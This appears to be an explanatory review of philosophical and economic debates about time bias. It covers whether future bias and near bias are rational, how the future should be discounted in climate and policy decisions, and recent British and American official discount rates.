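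Greene and colleagues think the difference between good and bad meals could support a replacement argument. If the difference between past and future justified the bias, it should do so equally for pleasures and pains. A defender can't explain why the bias survives in one case and not the other by saying that a bad meal is worse than a good meal is good, because that would make the ten past meals and the one future meal worse in the same proportion. The inconsistency looks arbitrary, but it might only show that people care too little about future pleasures.

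### Does the explanation discredit the preference?

Even if future bias evolved because we can't change the past, it might not be a mistake. *Future bias in action* compares it to our distaste for grass, which presumably evolved because grass does not nourish us. Nobody calls that distaste irrational. We also crave fat and carbohydrates because food used to be scarce, but many people reject this craving now that it makes them ill. Both preferences evolved, so their origin can't explain why we treat them differently.

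The rule of thumb behind near bias is easier to fault than the one behind future bias. Everyone agrees that an unlikely pleasure is worth less, so if someone has already allowed for the odds, discounting the pleasure again for being distant counts its improbability twice. There is no similar agreement that a pain matters less when we can't control it. If I can't change a pain, I have good reason not to spend effort on it, but it does not obviously matter less. Phillips points out that someone who was certain to be tortured this afternoon would care about it far more than if it were already over, although she could change neither.

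*Future bias in action* draws a conclusion more favourable to future bias. Giving people control over the past reduced the bias, which should not have happened if it were simply hard-wired. The researchers therefore suspect that we have a more general tendency to care less about whatever we think we can't change. This tendency is easier to defend than a blind instinct because it responds to a reason. They add that this does not prove future bias rational, especially since much of the bias remained.

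So although Greene calls the evolutionary story an "error theory", it explains only how so many people *could* be wrong. Greene needs that explanation, but Greene and Sullivan still have to rely on the harm in cases like Billy's to show that these people *are* wrong.

### Do the two biases have a common source?

If both biases had a single cause, it would be harder to excuse only one of them. Latham, Miller and Norton (2023) looked for signs of a shared cause in *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*. They recruited 460 people and analysed responses from 215. Each person was asked whether they would prefer a meal tomorrow or in a year, and whether they would prefer one yesterday or tomorrow. Future-biased people were more likely to be near-biased too, with a moderate association of 0.36 on a scale where 0 means none. The researchers argue that defenders of the hybrid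 view should now have to explain what makes the two biases different.

The link did not hold up in two further experiments, which Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024) reported in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*. They analysed 241 people in one and 503 in the other. In this story, a life-saving pill causes three days of intense feelings or sensations, such as pain, euphoria or an unpleasant smell, at some point in the following year. The two biases again seemed to go together, but only because people with no preference on one question tended to have none on the other. When the researchers left those people out, they found no association, whereas leaving them out of the earlier study had not changed the result.

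Latham and colleagues also asked whether both biases depend on something irrelevant, such as the kind of experience. They found no difference between sensations and moods, or between tastes, smells, sights and touch. Whether the experience was good or bad did matter, but differently for each bias. People were more often future-biased about bad experiences than good ones in the first experiment, but not in the second. In both experiments, people tended to want bad experiences sooner, which is the reverse of near bias, perhaps because they wanted to avoid months of dread.

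This is weak support for a common cause, but Greene's explanation does not depend on one. Greene treats near bias as a stand-in for probability and future bias as a stand-in for control, and a person could rely heavily on one but not the other.

### The passage of time

The control explanation also appeals to some people who want to *defend* future bias. If nothing we do can affect the past, ignoring it looks like a useful habit that does no harm. Tarsney (2017), in *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, rejects this defence with a variation on Newcomb's problem. In the original, a reliable predictor has given you $1 million only if he foresaw that you would turn down a further $1,000. Turning down the $1,000 can't affect what he has already done, but it is strong evidence that he gave you the $1 million.

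In Tarsney's version, the stakes are a greater pain in the past or a lesser one in the future. Future bias affects the decision of someone who goes by what her choice is evidence for. If she cares about past pain, she will accept the lesser pain as a sign that she was spared the greater one, and if she doesn't, she will refuse. *Bias Towards the Future* adds that people who consider only what their choices cause can face the same decision if they think backward causation might be possible.

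Greene can welcome this result because he used control to explain future bias away, not to justify it. Tarsney thinks it leaves defenders of future bias with only one of their two standard arguments, the one from the passage of time.

That argument goes back to Prior's 1959 article "Thank Goodness That's Over". Someone who says this after a painful operation is glad that it is *past*. She is not glad about its date, which was the same beforehand. Prior concluded that being past is a real feature of events, not just a matter of coming before something else. If time really passes, a future pain will become present and a past pain never will again, which seems a good reason to mind the future one more.

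Karhu doubts that this is an independent reason, because a pain that "will be present" is just a future pain. Many philosophers also deny that time passes in Prior's sense. People's beliefs about time don't seem to drive the bias either. According to *Bias Towards the Future*, participants were less future-biased after reading a description of our world as one where time does not pass, but their own beliefs about whether it does had no detectable effect.

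Karhu also thinks the argument is about the wrong kind of time. If you were going to travel back to the year 1350 tomorrow and undergo ten hours of agony there, you would dread it as much as if it were due tomorrow in the ordinary way. The agony is centuries in the past, but you care about whether it comes later in *your* life.

To justify this, Karhu proposes that you have a self-interested reason to care about your future self because that person will develop out of you, but not the same reason to care about the past self you developed from. In one of his cases, you will be vaporised tonight and, by pure chance, an exact duplicate will appear in your bed. This seems almost as bad as dying. Now suppose you learn that you are the duplicate, and that the original was vaporised last night. The news is unsettling, but not nearly as bad.

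These reactions may themselves just be future bias, so Karhu adds an argument that does not depend on it. Surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant the halves into two bodies, creating Lefty and Righty. Before the operation, the man has reason to care fully about both. If such concern also applied backward in time, Lefty should care fully about the original man, and so share his concern for Righty. Lefty would then have to mind Righty's pain as much as his own, which is absurd.

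A temporally neutral person can deny that caring about someone requires sharing all his interests. Lefty could care about every pain the original man felt, because those pains are part of Lefty's own history, without caring about Righty's pains, which are not part of it. Karhu admits that the link between caring and sharing interests is open to doubt.

Karhu's proposal still changes what the distant friend case can show. If we don't care whether other people's pain is past or future, Karhu can explain why, since other people's past and future selves don't develop out of mine. If we do care, as the Freddie study suggests, Greene and Sullivan can't appeal to a contrast between our own pain and other people's. But the simplest version of Karhu's view gives past experiences no self-interested weight, and most people in the astronaut study preferred ten past favourite meals to one in the future.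 Karhu could instead say that concern for one's past self is only weaker than concern for one's future self.

Phillips thinks both sides are wrong to ask whether future bias is rational. On her view, we can assess a preference between two experiences only if the person could imagine both properly, including how they would feel. Suppose a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a lesser one in your future. To appreciate the past holiday, you have to imagine living through it, which means imagining it as present. But to compare it with the future one as the offer requires, you also have to imagine it as past, and you can't do both at once. If you imagine only remembering the past holiday, you are comparing a memory with a holiday instead of comparing two holidays.

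Phillips argues that near bias escapes this problem because we can define it by what people do, such as putting off the dentist. Near bias could then be irrational even though future bias is neither rational nor irrational, and the hybrid view's uneven treatment of the two would no longer be puzzling. But her requirement seems too strict, and she allows that the best response may be to reject it. Parfit's patient can think about how ten hours of surgery would feel, and then about when it took place, without picturing both at once.

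## Cleopatra's dessert: what the argument means for future generations

Jack, Billy and Parfit's patient all care about their own pleasures and pains. In 1992 Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen considered a pleasure that one person enjoys and another suffers for. In their example, you have just turned twenty-one and learn that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert one evening. They asked whether anything could justify this.

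Exponential discounting gives harms less weight the further in the future they are. It divides a harm t years away by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 1% a year, (1.01)^200 is about 7.3, so a million deaths 200 years from now count as about 137,000 deaths today.

| Yearly rate | What a million deaths in 200 years count as today |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 819,000 |
| 0.5% | 369,000 |
| 1% | 137,000 |
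| 1.5% | 51,000 |
| 5% | 58 |

At an annual discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts as much as about 300 million deaths in 400 years. Cowen and Parfit put the figure at more than a billion, but it doesn't reach that until about 425 years. The Cleopatra example works at a much lower rate. She lived roughly 2,050 years ago, so even at 1%, one death in her day counts as much as about 700 million deaths now. At that rate, giving her a dessert worth a hundred-millionth of a life would justify letting someone die today.

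These figures are objectionable only if the discount reflects pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight just because it comes later. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that humanity dies out and leaves nobody to be harmed, the expected number of deaths in 200 years is about 819,000. A temporally neutral person accepts that reduction because it reflects only the risk of extinction. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used this 0.1% and no pure time preference, while the economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%. Mogensen (2019) argues in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?* that disagreements of this kind largely explain why the two differed over how fast to cut emissions.

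Rising wealth is another reason to discount future consumption. Economists often use a formula from Frank Ramsey, r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate for consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, r is 2% even when δ is zero. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene quotes the philosopher John Broome, who sees no inconsistency in discounting goods but not well-being.

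### What carries over

Greene and Sullivan's 2015 argument concerns a person's attitude to her own life, and only part of it, the charge of arbitrariness, applies to other people's lives. If my toothache matters no less because it will happen next year, it is hard to see why a stranger's should matter less because it will happen next century. A government cannot escape the charge by pointing out that it also has good reasons to discount, such as uncertainty. Greene argues that a preference can be arbitrary even if nearness is only one of the reasons for it.

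The appeal to compensation does not extend to future generations. The child who waits for a second marshmallow gets to eat it, but if Cleopatra skips dessert to save you, she gets nothing in return. So a philosopher could accept everything in the 2015 paper and still hold that Cleopatra should save for her own old age but need not give up anything for you.

One argument for discounting within a life also does not apply between generations. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) points out that some utilitarians count whether people get what they want, however odd their wants, so a basketball fan's preference that her team win sooner counts. But no single person is on both sides of a trade between generations, so there is no such preference to satisfy.

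Giving up future bias changes very little here. An official deciding how much to spend on preventing famine may care about the victims of past famines, but their number is the same under every budget, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Pure time preference matters more for future catastrophes. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend a declining concern for future well-being, partly by arguing that we have special duties to some people and not others. Their defence therefore depends partly on relationships, which Greene thinks explain much of what economists have attributed to time.

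### Two engineering projects

In *Social bias, not time bias*, Greene asks the reader to choose between two engineering projects. One will bring a moderate benefit to the next generation, and the other a very large benefit to people several generations later. Greene thinks social bias explains a preference for the first project better than near bias, which leads someone to take one cookie now over two in ten minutes. A socially biased person prefers a benefit because it goes to people who seem socially closer to her, even though it is no greater than the alternative after allowing for probability.

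Part of the case rests on what makes people impatient. Suppose you can have one cookie now or two in ten hours, but you would spend those hours unconscious in a stasis chamber, so the wait would feel like a few seconds. The single cookie becomes much less tempting, even though the delay is just as long. A child who asks to go to bed early on Christmas Eve is also trying to make the wait feel shorter. If near bias is about enduring a wait, it can't apply to the centuries after our deaths, because we won't experience them.

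Greene also cites experiments in which people showed less time bias on behalf of others than for themselves. This evidence is weaker because the experiments compared past events with future ones, so they measured future bias rather than near bias. The later astronaut study also found no such difference.

The Cleopatra example illustrates the point better than the experiments do. Greene doubts that she would care whether her dessert killed someone in 1522 or in 2022, since both would be complete strangers to her, though she might well care whether the victim was a commoner or a queen. Greene also asks readers who write philosophy to imagine that all philosophical inquiry stops soon after their death and resumes many years later, when people start by reading the old work. Greene thinks their writing would still matter to them, however long the gap.

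This is hard to test outside thought experiments, because people who live later are usually also less connected to us. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* describes distant generations as in a sense "the ultimate outgroup" and predicts that altruism will weaken with distance in time. We would expect the same pattern whether people care less because of the distance in time itself or because of the weaker connection.

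Greene has proposals for each of the two camps that set discount rates. Economists who set them by ethics, such as Stern, often want δ to be zero. Greene suggests they defend this as a rejection of social bias, which would connect their work to the livelier debate about giving to strangers who are alive today. Greene thinks this defence would also help with the standard objection that nobody can share finite resources equally among infinitely many future periods without discounting at least a little. The same difficulty would arise if infinitely many people were alive at once, and it would be arbitrary to solve it by favouring those who live fewer miles away. In both cases, Greene suggests a very slight preference for people who are socially close.

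This is hard to reconcile with what Greene says about Cleopatra. If a victim in 1522 and a victim in 2022 are equally distant from her, social distance stops growing at some point, and everyone beyond that point gets the same weight. Infinitely many people with the same small weight still outweigh everybody else. Social distance would have to keep growing forever to answer the objection.

The other camp wants discount rates to reflect people's actual preferences. Greene advises them to at least rename the "pure rate of time preference" an "estimate of social preference" or, more ambitiously, to measure social preference directly. In studies of social discounting, people imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them and choose, for instance, between $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given rank. Researchers vary the sums until the participant is indifferent between the two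 options.

Greene thinks this could explain why, when researchers ask people about saving lives at different dates, the yearly discount rate they seem to use falls as the dates get further away. Suppose that people count a stranger's life as worth a tenth of the life of someone close to them, no matter when the stranger lives. A researcher who reads this as a discount for time will calculate a yearly rate of 2.3% for strangers a century away, 1.2% for those two centuries away and 0.2% for those a thousand years away.

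### Children, grandchildren and strangers

Explaining a preference by social distance doesn't justify it. Stern wrote in 2008 that partiality towards nearer generations was the only ethical argument with "some traction" for a positive δ. Mogensen examines how strong that argument is. The philosopher Simon Caney had objected that a person's place in time does not make her needs less pressing or lower her moral status. Mogensen replies that people can care more about their spouses than about anyone else without thinking that everyone else has a lower moral status.

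Mogensen examines the version that discounts for kinship, on which we may favour our children, then our grandchildren a little less, and so on down the generations. Parfit accepted this but denied that it could support a standard discount rate. His first reason was that family ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen answers that it seems much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger. That is surely right, but it shows only that kinship can strengthen the case against a harm, not that Cleopatra may kill a stranger for dessert.

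Parfit's other objection is stronger. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant discount rate eventually breaks this rule. Mogensen accepts that the rate must therefore fall towards zero, and doesn't mind that later generations may then overturn earlier plans, because a society's members change over time, even if such inconsistency may be a fault in one person.

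Mogensen then uses Parfit's rule to test Nordhaus's 1.5%. At that rate, people living in 500 years would count for so little that one of us would have to outweigh 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this takes "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Kinship also gives no reason to discount people who are not our descendants. Climate change will do most of its harm in developing countries, where a taxpayer in a rich country may never have descendants.

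Mogensen thinks these limits largely disappear when a decision concerns humanity as a whole, as climate policy does. On this view, which Mogensen calls global collectivism, everyone now alive shares reasons to be partial. No living person is an outsider, so the comparison with 1,710 strangers does not arise, and all future people are "our" descendants. But parents favour their children because of a close relationship, and it is not obvious that humanity has a similar relationship with the next generation and a weaker one with the generation after that.

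### Interest rates and unpaid debts

Many economists would rather take discount rates from financial markets than argue about partiality. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, examines four reasons for doing so and rejects three. Some economists infer a society's values from how its government invests, but this shows at most what governments value, and ethics may show that they should value something else. Others argue that if a project earns less than the market rate, future people would gain more from an ordinary investment. But market returns leave out the harm investments do to third parties, including pollution. The third reason is that a policy is good if the winners *could* compensate the losers, but this does not help losers who are never compensated.

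Kelleher is more sympathetic to the fourth. If people in the future could pay us to pollute less, a payment of $100 in fifty years would be worth about $23 to a polluter today at a 3% interest rate, because $23 in the bank would grow to $100 by then. An economist who wants to set a pollution tax that imitates this bargain has to discount at the interest rate. This converts later dollars into present ones without treating later people as less important. Kelleher thinks philosophers may have spent decades criticising Nordhaus for ranking later people below present ones when he was calculating a tax of this kind.

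This defence is only partial. The tax should use the interest rates of the imagined efficient economy, and Nordhaus needs further assumptions to infer those rates from the ones we observe. He also gives the present generation the right to pollute without really defending that choice.

Kelleher's bargain complicates the earlier point about compensation, because present people could borrow to pay for their sacrifice and leave later generations to repay the loan with interest. A sacrifice for the future therefore need not be a pure loss. But Nordhaus does not recommend such transfers, so the present generation is a net loser in his account.

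The model also gives Greene some support. Its consumers typically live for one period and care less about each successive generation of their descendants, so the number that looks like impatience in the equations describes a weakening concern for other people, much as Greene says it should.

### Giving up a comfortable retirement

Sung (2023), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, argues from near bias to a duty to help strangers who are suffering now. Suppose you give a stranger's present welfare a tenth of the weight of your own, and discount your own future welfare at 5% a year. You then care less about your own welfare more than about 47 years from now than about the stranger's welfare today. People with some financial security usually pay for charitable gifts out of savings, so the cost falls on their distant future selves, whom they care less about. Sung concludes that they should give more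 and save less for a comfortable old age.

One objection is that a near-biased person will already have cut her saving until the last $100 she saves is worth no more to her than $100 spent today. Donating from her savings would then be as much of a sacrifice as donating from her current spending. Sung replies that social pressure leads many people to save more than their bias would suggest.

Greene and Sullivan would object to starting from near bias. Sung answers that the argument depends only on people being near-biased, whether or not they should be, and that they must either give up the bias or accept what follows from it. A temporally neutral person can take the first option. She may still have strong duties to the poor, but not because she cares less about her own old age.

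Sung also thinks that proper concern for other people means sharing their near bias, and so caring more about their present suffering than their distant suffering. This doesn't support discounting future generations. A woman born in 2200 will care most about what is happening to her in her present, and sharing that bias gives us no reason to care less about her just because she lives long after us.

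### Official discount rates in 2026

British and American guidance on discount rates have recently moved in opposite directions. In November 2023, the White House budget office replaced its 2003 rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2%. The Trump administration rescinded the change in January 2025 (Robinson, *Guidance is not enough*), which brought back the 2003 rules (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and $1,200 at 7%.

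The British Treasury's manual for judging public projects, the Green Book, used a discount rate of 3.5% until this year. That figure consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growing wealth and 1% for catastrophic risk. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 3% for the first thirty years and lower rates after that. In September the Treasury said it would cut the rate to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters.

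The recommended cut comes from a lower growth forecast and an allowance for rare economic disasters. Freeman and Groom left pure time preference at 0.5%, so the cut doesn't reflect a change of mind about future people. They note that some views of welfare require pure time preference to be zero, and that good evidence about society's preferences is scarce. Greene would want studies of those preferences to measure social distance directly.

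Until now, officials assessing very long projects have also had to repeat the calculation with pure time preference set to zero. Freeman and Groom would drop this test and have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. For projects lasting more than 125 years, they recommend a full analysis of welfare instead of a standard rate.

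They also propose a starting rate of 1.5% for projects such as preparing for pandemics. The rate is lower because such projects help most when society is in trouble, and an extra pound does more good then. It does not depend on which generation benefits.
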